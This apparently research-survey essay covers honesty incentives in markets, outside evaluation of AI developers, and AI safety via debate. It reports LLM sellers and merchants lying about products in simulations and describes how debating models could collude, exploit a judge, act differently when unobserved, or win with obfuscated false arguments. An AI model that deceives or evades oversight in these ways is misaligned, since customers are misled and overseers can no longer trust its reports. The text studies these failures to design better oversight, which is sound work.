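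These results come from theory and numerical calculations, without data from real markets. The model also assumes that ratings reflect service quality, so it leaves out the fake reviews that an owner of many agents could easily produce.

### Ratings and staked warrants

Lei and colleagues tested ratings and stakes in a simulated market called TruthMarketTwin. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all run by GPT-4o, a model released in 2024, traded for ten rounds. Sellers chose what quality to make and what quality to advertise, and the platform fixed the prices:

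| | Cost to make | Price | Worth to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | $4 | $8 | $12 |
| Low quality | $2 | $3 | $4 |

A seller who passes off a low-quality item as a high-quality one earns $6 instead of $4, and the buyer loses $4. In one version of the market, buyers could only give sellers good or bad ratings. In the other, sellers could also attach a "warrant" to an item by staking $8 on a claim that it was high-quality. If the item was low-quality, the buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the stake, leaving the seller with a $2 loss on the sale. Lying about warranted items therefore becomes less profitable than honesty once buyers challenge more than a quarter of the lies.

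Lei and colleagues ran each version five times, with these average results per run:

| | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Items sold as better than they were | 46 | 14 |
| All items sold | 357 | 462 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Warrants have an advantage over ratings when the market is about to close. Anyone who cheats loses their stake immediately, so the threat of losing it deters cheating even in the last round.

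However, the comparison is not a fair test of reputation. Buyers had so much money that they bought every item on sale, so bad ratings never lost a seller a sale. The sellers' instructions suggested that good ratings might attract buyers. A seller who understood the market would have lied about every item, but sellers misdescribed only 13% of the items they sold in the ratings-only market.

The same flaw makes the effect of warrants hard to interpret. Since items without a warrant also sold, a seller could have kept lying and not offered one. The threat of losing the stake therefore can't explain all of the improvement. The instructions about warrants may have made the sellers think more about honesty.

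Lei and colleagues also sent the sellers messages about financial pressure. When the message was about rising platform fees, sellers misdescribed 7 items per run with ratings alone and 0 with warrants. The number fell from 10 to 1 when the message was about a debt, but only from 10 to 8 when it was about a price war. These figures are rough because each condition had five runs and the results varied widely between runs.

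The researchers also questioned the sellers in every round of the ratings-only market, without letting them remember the questions. Sellers always said they would sell low-quality goods if the current round were the last, and in 63% of answers they said they would take a new identity if they had collected many bad reviews. These questions were hypothetical, but sellers also actually took new identities about 11 times per run.

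### Penalties based on complaints

In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated markets in which a low rating reduces a seller's sales. Thirty AI merchants, each representing a real brand, wrote product listings after seeing only some of a product's true features. Under pressure to win sales, they invented other features. Even when instructed to be honest, they fabricated features at rates between 63% and 80%, depending on the model.

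The platform cannot check these claims. It sees only complaints, some of which come by mistake from customers who got what they were promised. Yang and colleagues designed a rule that lowers a merchant's rating by

*c*(1 + 3.6*R*) × (complaint rate − 0.075)

whenever the complaint rate is above 7.5%. Here *R* is the merchant's current rating, from 0 to 1, and *c* sets the overall severity. Honest merchants attract complaints from about 5% of their customers, so they normally escape the penalty.

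The rule penalizes highly rated merchants more harshly because customers check a trusted seller's claims less carefully. The same lie therefore draws fewer complaints when a trusted seller tells it, and a flat penalty would deter trusted sellers least. For the same excess of complaints, a merchant with the top rating loses 4.6 times as much as one with a rating of zero. The figure of 3.6 depends on an assumption about how quickly scrutiny falls as trust rises, which Yang and colleagues did not measure.

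The allowance for mistaken complaints in Yang and colleagues' rule protected honest merchants, who kept all their sales. They kept 89% under the same rule without the allowance, 91% under a flat penalty with no allowance, and 96% under three established rating methods.

The penalty protected customers partly by steering them away from merchants with low ratings, but by itself it hardly changed how much the merchants lied. Similarly, Cahyono found that unexplained penalties did little to stop language models from colluding.

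Merchants became more honest only when their software added a short note after each fall in their rating. The note, which did not mention honesty, reminded them to watch their rating and sales and to reconsider what might have caused the drop. When the note stayed in their memory, fabrication rates fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models with the highest rates, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A generic note shown at the same times made almost no difference, with or without the penalty.

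The condition for honest trade assumes that an agent works out how much he will lose by cheating. These models apparently did not connect their lost sales to their own false claims until prompted. A platform can choose its rating rule, but it may be unable to make merchants use the note, which runs in their own software. Yang and colleagues tested fairly old models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and more capable models may need less prompting.

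More capable merchants may also find it easier to exploit the 7.5% limit on complaints. Yang and colleagues told the models to lie just enough to stay under the limit, but they lied far too much and their ratings collapsed. A merchant that calculated perfectly could mislead about 2% of customers without being penalized. If satisfied customers complained by mistake four times as often, the platform would have to allow more complaints, and such a merchant could mislead 12.5%.

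## Market discipline and paid information intermediaries

A low rating hurts a dishonest merchant only if customers act on it. Market discipline, in which customers, lenders and investors take their business elsewhere, requires that they can tell good work from bad, bear the loss when the work is bad, and are able to leave. A household in a town with one water company may know that the water is bad and suffer from it, but it can't switch. A patient whose insurer pays every bill can switch clinics, but has little reason to avoid an overpriced one.

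### Managers and depositors

Someone who owns a few shares in each of a hundred companies gains almost nothing by studying how one of them is run. Fama (1980), in *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm*, argues that the job market disciplines managers instead. Employers look at how a manager's firm has performed when they decide what to offer her, so poor work lowers her later wages. Managers also have reason to watch each other, because working for a badly run firm lowers their market value.

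Suppose a manager spends company money on comforts worth $100,000 to her, and employers respond by paying her $10,000 a year less for the rest of her career. At 5% interest, the lost pay is worth about $125,000 today if she has 20 years left to work, which is enough to deter her. With ten years left, it is worth only $77,000, so the job market does little to restrain managers close to retirement. The deterrent also depends on employers recognizing that she caused the company's poor results. If they attribute half of the shortfall to bad luck and cut her pay by only $5,000 a year, even a manager with 20 years left gains from the spending.

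Calomiris and Kahn (1991), in *The Role of Demandable Debt in Structuring Optimal Banking Arrangements*, use the threat of withdrawal to explain why banks let depositors take their money out at any time. A banker whose loans are going bad may be tempted to make off with what is left. Depositors who notice in time can force the bank to close before that happens by withdrawing their money. But watching a bank takes effort, and each depositor would rather leave it to the others. Calomiris and Kahn argue that paying depositors in the order they arrive solves this problem, because those who watch the bank get paid first.

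Suppose a bank owes $100 to each of ten depositors, and there is a 10% chance that it will get into trouble and have only $700 left. One depositor is already watching and will start a run at the first sign of trouble. If the bank pays in order of arrival, she gets $100 and the other nine get about $67 on average. Any of the nine who also watched would get $100 instead, so watching is worth about $3.33 to each of them. If the bank divided the $700 equally, a second watcher would get $70 like everyone else and would gain nothing from her effort.

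A government guarantee removes depositors' reason to watch the banker under either rule, since each depositor gets $100 whatever the banker does. Governments offer guarantees because depositors sometimes run on sound banks out of fear that others will. But the guarantor then bears the loss from bad banking, so it has to monitor banks directly through inspections.

Depositors with money at risk don't always monitor their banks well either. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, about 94% of its deposits were uninsured, according to the Federal Reserve's review of its own supervision of the bank. The bank had been reporting large unrealised losses on its bonds for months, but most depositors stayed until a run in which customers withdrew more than $40 billion in a day. The government then protected all the deposits, which gives large depositors at other banks some reason to expect the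 same.

### More rating agencies, fewer analysts

Most investors rely on intermediaries such as credit rating agencies and stock analysts instead of studying a company's accounts closely. These intermediaries have interests of their own, and two studies of natural changes in competition give conflicting evidence on whether competition makes them more accurate.

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the issuer is to default. Moody's and S&P dominated the business until Fitch grew into a serious rival. Fitch's market share grew faster in some industries than in others, and *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses this difference to compare the two older agencies' ratings under different amounts of competition. Where Fitch's share grew, the older agencies' ratings went up, typically by a fraction of one step on a scale of about 20. Their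 ratings also became less closely correlated with the interest rates investors demanded and worse at predicting default. Companies becoming safer could explain the higher ratings, but not why the ratings became less informative.

The weakness of this design is that Fitch did not expand at random. It may have gained the most market share in industries where ratings would have risen anyway. Bae, Kang and Wang re-examined the result in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries.

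Evidence on government debt is mixed too. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers ratings from 2000 to 2016. S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, did, even though DBRS seems to have been fairly lenient. Regulatory pressure weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to win business. The effect of a new competitor therefore seems to depend on which agency it is and how closely regulators are watching.

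*Competition and Bias* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2010) studies a loss of competition among analysts at brokerage houses. These analysts forecast companies' earnings, and their forecasts tend to be too optimistic, partly because the brokerages want business from the same companies. When two brokerages merge and each has an analyst covering the same oil company, the merged firm often fires one of them. The oil company's prospects are unlikely to have caused the merger, so its loss of an analyst is close to random.

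Hong and Kacperczyk compared stocks that both merging brokerage houses had covered with similar stocks that were not affected. In the year after a merger, the affected stocks had fewer analysts, and forecasts for them became more optimistic. The effect was considerably larger than a simple comparison of stocks with many analysts and stocks with few would suggest. That comparison can mislead because analysts may prefer to cover companies they are already optimistic about, which would make heavily covered stocks look more prone to bias than they are.

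The merger design is the stronger of the two, because brokerages did not merge to change the coverage of particular stocks, whereas Fitch had good reason to be selective about its markets. But the mergers also changed who made the forecasts. If merged firms tended to keep their more optimistic analysts, the average forecast would have risen even if no analyst had changed their behaviour. The affected stocks were also popular enough for both merging brokerages to cover, so the result may not apply to obscure ones.

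### Who pays, who chooses and how soon errors show

If both results are right, the difference probably lies in how the two kinds of intermediary do business:

| | Credit ratings | Earnings forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Usually the company that issues the bond | Largely investors, through trading fees |
| Who chooses the source | The issuer | Investors, who can compare many forecasts |
| When errors show | Perhaps years later, if the bond defaults | When the company next reports its earnings |

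Rating agencies once charged investors, but Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P followed in 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), Jiang, Stanford and Xie found that Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P while only Moody's was charging issuers. The gap disappeared once S&P also began charging them, because S&P's ratings rose.

The effect of a new competitor also depends on who pays it. Xia (2014), in *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?*, studied companies already rated by S&P that Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, began to rate. S&P's ratings then became more responsive to the companies' credit risk, the opposite of what Becker and Milbourn found when the new competitor was Fitch, which issuers paid. Egan-Jones could damage S&P's reputation, but it had little to offer issuers who wanted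 a more favorable rating.

Letting issuers choose which agency's rating to publish can mislead investors even when every agency is honest. Suppose each agency mistakenly gives a good rating to 20% of bad bonds, and that their mistakes are independent. If an issuer can ask two agencies and publish only the rating it prefers, 36% of bad bonds end up with a good rating. With five agencies, the figure is 67%. If an issuer that asked two agencies had to publish both ratings, only 4% of bad bonds would show two good ones.

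*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models issuers shopping for ratings from agencies that can inflate them. The issuer sees a rating before deciding whether to buy it, so an agency that gives a bad one earns nothing. The agency weighs the fee against the business it will lose if the bond fails and investors stop trusting it. It is most tempted to inflate a rating when many investors take ratings at face value and when it has little to lose by being caught, both of which are more likely in a boom. The market can work less well with competing agencies than with a monopoly, because issuers can turn to another agency.

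Competition also shrinks the future profits that keep a rating agency honest. An agency that earns $1 per period and values next period's dollar at 90 cents has future business worth $9. It will refuse to inflate a rating for an extra $6 now if doing so would certainly lose it that business. But if a rival takes half of its customers, its future business is worth only $4.50, and it will inflate the rating.

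Making issuers pay in advance, whatever the rating, would remove a rating agency's immediate reason to please them. Issuers could still take their next bond to another agency, so it would help if someone else chose the agency, as Duflo and colleagues did with auditors in Gujarat.

Investors don't always want accurate ratings, so they may not demand these changes. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a complaint that rating quality has "surprisingly few friends", since issuers want high ratings and investors dislike downgrades. An investor who already owns a bond loses money when an agency downgrades it, and a fund allowed to hold only highly rated bonds might have to sell. The same fund may welcome a generous rating on a high-yielding bond it wants to buy. Issuers and investors then share an interest in inflated ratings, and the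 fund's clients bear the loss.

### Outside evaluators of AI developers

Customers of AI developers can judge some of the product for themselves, such as whether a program written by a coding agent does its job, but they can't see how the model behaved in training or what the developer's unreleased models are doing. Outsiders depend largely on evaluators to whom the developers give access for this information.

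In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that they should have "editorial independence". But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies have sought significant control over what evaluators publish. The companies feared that trade secrets would reach their rivals. A third person said that information a developer regards as a trade secret may also be what an outsider needs to judge the risk.

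The agreements that followed differ a good deal. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR, the nonprofit that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. EconoTimes's *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes who controls the redactions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named four assessors, including METR. Two of the others, Apollo Research and Transluce, have published their terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026), respectively.

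| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six staff, with access similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests |
| What the developer can keep out | Material in agreed categories; Anthropic decides what belongs in them | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
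| What the evaluator can disclose about the limits | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

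The right to reveal that something has been redacted is valuable because a sceptical buyer can draw conclusions from silence only if she knows that the developer had something to show. She still can't safely assume the worst, because a developer would also want to hide good results that might help its competitors.

METR's work at Anthropic shows the value and the limits of these terms. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator that Anthropic had chosen could therefore disagree with it in public. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence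 that METR found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing, but readers mostly cannot check its reasoning and have to rely on METR much as bondholders rely on a rating agency.

Payment is less of a problem here than it is for credit ratings. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing, equipment and workspace, and Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. The bigger problem is that developers pick their evaluators, and OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff. An evaluator that doesn't need a developer's money still needs the developer to grant it access, and may worry about being invited back. In the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, any of the companies could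 withdraw partway through.

Anthropic has compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. But a bank can't dismiss its examiners, whereas Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report is some evidence against the harshest version of this criticism, since METR published an unwelcome finding.

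OpenAI's programme has drawn similar complaints. Many safety researchers told NPR that it falls far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but agrees that the access is less than Altman promised. He also thinks the fourth assessor, Goodfire, looks more like a contractor, because its findings will mainly be for OpenAI's own researchers.

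An evaluator's mistakes may also take a long time to discover. An analyst's forecast can be checked against actual results within months, but if an evaluator wrongly concludes that a model is safe, years may pass before any harm reveals the error.

Evaluators don't need special access to test released models, so they can rank them publicly without asking the developers. A public ranking avoids the shopping problem because a developer can't suppress a poor score by hiring a different tester. But developers may learn to do well on the particular tests without making their models safer elsewhere. Such a ranking also can't cover models that a developer uses only internally. Market discipline is weakest for these models because they have no customers who could leave, and they are also the ones on which Transluce may not publish results.

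### Harms to people who are not customers

A customer has good reason to care whether an AI agent cuts corners on her tasks, because she gets the bad work. Other harms fall mostly on people other than the customer. Hugging Face was not buying anything from the OpenAI agents that attacked it in July 2026, and switching to another developer would not have protected it. Switching also would not protect people whose data an agent steals for someone else, or everyone who would suffer if a model helped cause a catastrophe.

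Better information about AI agents doesn't give buyers a financial reason to avoid harm to others. Suppose that each month the riskier of two agents would save a company $1,000 but, on average, do an extra $200 of damage to the company and $5,000 to others. A company that knows these figures and cares only about its own costs will still choose the riskier agent. It would choose the safer one if the law made the company pay for the damage to others, or if the law made the developer pay and the developer raised its price to match. Neither rule works for damage so large that nobody could pay for it.

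Investors may care about some harms that customers ignore, since lawsuits and new regulations can reduce the value of a developer's shares. But investors also profit if the developer takes a risk and gets away with it, and they can lose no more than they invested.

No study has shown that buyers of AI systems respond to evaluators' reports or safety rankings. It is too early to expect one for the assessments inside OpenAI, because Transluce's assessment was not due to begin until December. A fair test would have to separate the effect of a safety score from the effects of everything else that changes with a model release, including price and abilities.

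Restaurants are an easier case, since diners who fall ill bear the loss themselves and can eat somewhere else next time. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades assigned by public inspectors, whom the restaurants did not choose. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that restaurants' revenue became more sensitive to their hygiene and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. But Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), using more data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, did not find that grading reduced illness. They attribute the earlier result largely to a salmonella outbreak that had raised the number of cases before grading began.

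## Debate between AI systems: the design and the guarantees

Evaluators and customers see little of the AI models that a developer uses only internally, and even the developer's own staff may be unable to judge the work of a model more capable than they are. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having a second AI system point out the faults. The two systems argue before a human judge, and training rewards the winner. The developer can create a conflict of interest between the systems by choosing the rewards, whereas most principals have to find rivals whose interests already conflict.

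### How a debate works

The simplest version has two debaters, Alice and Bob, and five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the debate and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no reply that would change the judge's mind. The judge should not stop as soon as she feels sure, because she might have felt sure of Bali before she heard about the passport. Alice can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, because that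 would concede that Bob had a better answer than Alaska.

Both debaters are free to give the true answer, and Irving and colleagues hope that they will learn to do so, because a false answer would give the opponent something to attack. During training, a model that has learned to predict human verdicts can judge most of the debates, which saves human time. After training, the developer can use the debaters' answers without running any debates.

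### Why a short debate can settle a large question

If a debate lasted ten turns and the debater could choose among 20 statements at each turn, there would be about 10 trillion possible debates. The judge sees only one of them, but she can infer something about the rest, because a strong debater would have made a different reply if it would have saved the losing side. Similarly, an amateur who can't follow the moves of two professional Go players can still count the score at the end and conclude that the winner is probably the better player.

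Irving and colleagues also give an example in which the debaters count prime numbers. There are 172 primes below 1,024. Suppose Alice claims there are 173, and has to say how many lie in each half of the range. She says 97 below 512, which is right, and 76 from 512 upwards, where there are 75. Bob points to the upper half, and Alice has to divide her 76 between its two halves, so at least one of her new counts must be wrong. After ten halvings they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to test whether that number is prime and check that Alice's figures add up. If Alice had given the true count, Bob would have had no false count to point to.

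Finding one number in a range of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, would take only 100 halvings. Refereed delegation uses the same kind of search to settle disputes between two computer servers.

Irving and colleagues generalize this with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require. They replace the judge with a fast procedure *H*, whose running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. By itself, *H* can answer only fairly easy questions. If an AI system proposes solutions for *H* to check, *H* can settle some harder ones, and each further round of replies extends its reach. Alice can win a debate about question *q* if

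∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1.

This means that she can open with a statement *x*₀ and answer whatever Bob replies in each round, until *H* rules in her favour. If the number of rounds can also grow polynomially, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These include perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

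The theorem assumes debaters who have unlimited computing power and never make a mistake, and a judge who applies the right procedure without error. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and do not expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE. The assumption about computing power matters even for counting primes. The fastest method they cite takes about 2^(*n*/2) steps to count the primes below 2ⁿ, so no real Alice could give an honest count when *n* is 1,000.

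### What debate assumes about the debaters and the judge

Debate needs debaters with opposed rewards and equal ability, and a final claim that the judge can check. These conditions are like those under which Milgrom and Roberts's naive buyer learns the truth from rival sellers. Unlike those sellers, debaters can lie, so it must also be harder to defend a lie than to refute one.

Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but rejected the idea because the two could agree on a consistent set of lies. When one debater's gain is the other's loss, they have no joint profit to share, whereas a factory worker and an engineer can both profit if the worker pays the engineer to overlook his faulty pieces. Taking turns at winning doesn't help the debaters either, since each would still win only half the time.

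However, opposed rewards in training do not guarantee opposed aims. A model may learn an aim that only coincided with winning during training, and the two debaters may share it because they are often copies of one model. Bob might then let a lie pass if it served that aim. In a June 2026 interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the 2018 proposal, gave an example of training that failed to carry over. DeepMind had trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions, and it was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. After the team added some training on poetry, Sparrow still gave inoffensive answers to factual questions but would readily write racist poems.

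One reply is that rewards shape behaviour even when the players are copies of the same model. Two copies of a Go program try hard to beat each other because training has strengthened the moves that win. If a debater sometimes exposes its twin's lies and wins by doing so, training will strengthen that habit too. The reply is good as long as the model sometimes tries exposing lies and the verdicts continue to affect its training. It is weaker for a model that never tries, or that behaves differently when it can tell that nobody is training it. Irving and colleagues also mention a debater that hacks the system so that both sides win every time. Rewards also don't remove correlated errors, which copies of one model are especially likely to have.

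**Equal ability.** If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she can tell lies that he can't refute. Using copies of one model prevents this, though it also casts doubt on the debaters' independence. Speaking first or last may still be an advantage, but the debaters can make their statements simultaneously or hold a second debate in the opposite order. Irving and colleagues also suggest showing each debater the other's internal activity from earlier turns. Bob could then easily discover a deliberate lie, although he would still have to convince the judge.

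Debate depends on the judge being able to check a claim. A debate about whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody shows the judge the coin. Even when the evidence is available, people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. In a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, the last step may contain terms the judge has never seen. Irving and colleagues think she could sometimes still check the logic of that step, but they expect the idea to make readers uneasy.

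Debaters may also learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Irving told 80,000 Hours that a Go program trained only to beat one weak opponent develops bad habits and loses badly to strong players. He expects something similar whenever training continues long enough against a reward of fixed strength. A human judge whose skill doesn't improve along with the debaters' provides such a reward.

The central claim of the 2018 proposal is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In one example, the debaters can see a photograph of a cat and the judge cannot. Alice says a certain spot is the cat's green eye. Bob, who claims the animal is a dog, says the spot is a blade of grass. Alice answers that a blade of grass would continue to the top or bottom of a thin rectangle around the spot, and the green doesn't. Bob needs a new lie to protect each old one, and Alice only has to refute one of them.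 Irving and colleagues present the claim as something to test in each setting, and people soon found ways to lie that were hard to refute.

### Obfuscated arguments

At OpenAI, Beth Barnes ran debates between people about physics problems, with judges who had not seen the problems. As Irving told 80,000 Hours, her team found and fixed several ways for the dishonest side to win, but got stuck on one. A debater would give a long, complicated argument for a false answer, and neither side could find the error. The honest debater could only say that there was a flaw somewhere, and the liar would reply that anyone who knew of a flaw should be able to point to it.

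*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this "obfuscated arguments problem" with a large number *x* that is the product of two primes. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that *x* is not prime, but there is no known fast way to find its factors. Alice claims that *x* is prime. She divides the possible factors into, say, ten intervals and states of each that it contains no factor of *x*. Both debaters know that at least one of the ten statements is false, but neither knows which. Bob has to guess, and even if he guesses correctly, Alice divides that interval into ten smaller ones, so he has almost no chance of arriving at a factor.

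A Bob with unlimited computing power would find the factors, so the example does not contradict the PSPACE theorem. It shows that equal ability is not enough when the honest side has the harder task. Irving said in the interview that "we don't have a good solution to this problem", and that any method in which AI systems help people supervise those systems may have the same problem.

### Writing out the whole argument

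*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives a guarantee for debaters with limited computing power. The side arguing for the correct answer has a strategy that fits within its limit and gives it the larger expected payoff. The guarantee requires Alice to write out every step of an argument that people could check, so that Bob never has to search for a flaw in an argument nobody has spelled out. If she has written a program, for example, she must document how and why each piece works.

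*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) sets out a version of debate for judgments that vary from person to person. At each step, one debater, Alice, estimates the probability that the next entry in the argument is a 1 instead of a 0. She and the other debater, Bob, each supply a random number, and the sum determines the entry, so neither can choose it alone. If Bob thinks an estimate is wrong, he stops the debate and the judge checks only that step.

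The amount of checking depends on *K*, which measures how far small shifts in human judgment can move the final answer, and not on the length of the argument. But the constants in the proof are so large that if *K* is 1 and the disputed step is a human judgment, the formula requires tens of millions of answers to the same question. A practical version would have to work with far fewer. Writing everything out can also defeat the purpose of a debate. For example, to show that *x* is prime by ruling out factors, Alice would have to rule out every possible factor.

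### Letting Bob express doubt

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed "prover-estimator debate" so that the prover, Alice, could leave most of her argument unwritten and the estimator, Bob, could object without locating the flaw. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob gives the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether his estimate is too low or too high, and they repeat the process on that subclaim. In the last round, a human judges whether the chosen subclaim is true. If Alice has said "too low", her reward is 1 if it is true or 0 if it is false, minus Bob's estimate. In earlier rounds, her reward depends on whether Bob's new estimates are consistent with his previous one.

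Suppose the ten intervals came up in the last round and exactly one of them contained a factor. Bob could give each interval a 90% chance of containing none. If Alice picks one at random and says "too low", she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so she averages zero, as she would by saying "too high". But if she knew that a particular interval contained no factor, she could pick it, say "too low" and be certain to gain 0.1. Bob therefore doesn't need to know where the flaw is, as long as Alice can't improve on his estimates.

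Bob's freedom to doubt everything also makes an honest Alice's task harder, so her argument has to be "stable". If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a limit set in advance. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims can meet this condition only if ρ is at least 10. If each subclaim had a 10% chance of being wrong and exactly one failed each time, the argument would always fail.

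Let *d* be the number of times the debaters can split a claim. If Alice has a stable argument and knows the answer to every subclaim, she can earn an average of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) per debate, whatever Bob does. If she argues dishonestly, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward to roughly that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly. She therefore does best by answering correctly.

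This guarantee holds on average over many questions and for a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob finds his best reply to it. Bob's strategy may need far more computation than Alice's when there are many subclaims, because the bound includes the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split. With ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion. Each debate uses only one human judgment, but the reward for honesty can be small. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, the guaranteed average is 1/256, which could be hard to detect in noisy training. Three of the present authors found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem.

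### Sampling the evidence

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same stable problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can either show that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or choose a subclaim to dispute.

Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, no more than 49 papers support it, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of finding an error. But if Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single mistake could reverse the conclusion and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, so he can reject that argument as too sensitive.

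When the debaters split claims repeatedly, Bob's chance of catching a lie is at least 1/ρ^*d*. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, that is 1 in 64. About 190 debates, each ending in one human judgment, would give him a 95% chance of catching it at least once. If every split produced 99 subclaims, checking every final subclaim would take about 970,000 judgments.

| Protocol | What it requires of an honest Alice | What it guarantees | Human judgments |
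|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | Unlimited computing power and perfect play | Perfect play gives the right answer | One verdict per debate |
| *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* | A fully written argument | The honest side has a strategy that works against any opponent | A number that does not grow with the argument's length |
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues | A stable argument whose subclaims she can answer | Alice answers nearly all questions correctly if Bob replies well to her strategy | One per debate |
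| Li and colleagues | A stable argument | On every question, honesty is each side's best strategy, whatever the other does | About ρ^*d* × log *n*, where *n* is the question's length |

Li and colleagues' guarantee is stronger than that of prover-estimator debate because an honest debater doesn't have to predict what the opponent will do. They expect this to make training more stable. They also prove that no protocol can find a flaw with substantially fewer than ρ^*d* human judgments if it assumes nothing about how people judge. Reducing the number further would require using some regularity in human judgment.

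Both protocols deal with obfuscated arguments by rejecting fragile ones, even when the conclusion is true. If ρ is 4, Alice can't prove that a number *x* is prime by ruling out ten intervals, since she needs all ten. She could instead use the Miller–Rabin test, which starts from a randomly chosen number. A prime passes with every starting number, while an odd composite number fails with at least three quarters of them. The claim that *x* passes with most of 99 starting numbers is therefore stable. It is unclear how many important questions about science or policy have a stable argument of this kind.

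### Learning how the judge decides

These guarantees apply to debaters who already know how the judge will rule. Real debaters have to learn this from her verdicts, and in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (November 2026) study how many wrong answers debaters give while learning. In their model, debaters face a series of questions and after each one see the judge's decision but not the true answer.

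For some problems, adversarial debaters never learn to answer correctly, while cooperative debaters learn after a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperative debaters can choose arguments to learn about the judge from the verdict, whereas adversarial debaters choose arguments to win. This does not make cooperation a safe replacement for debate, because the result depends on the cooperating debaters wanting to find the truth, and a developer who could count on that would have much less need for an opponent.

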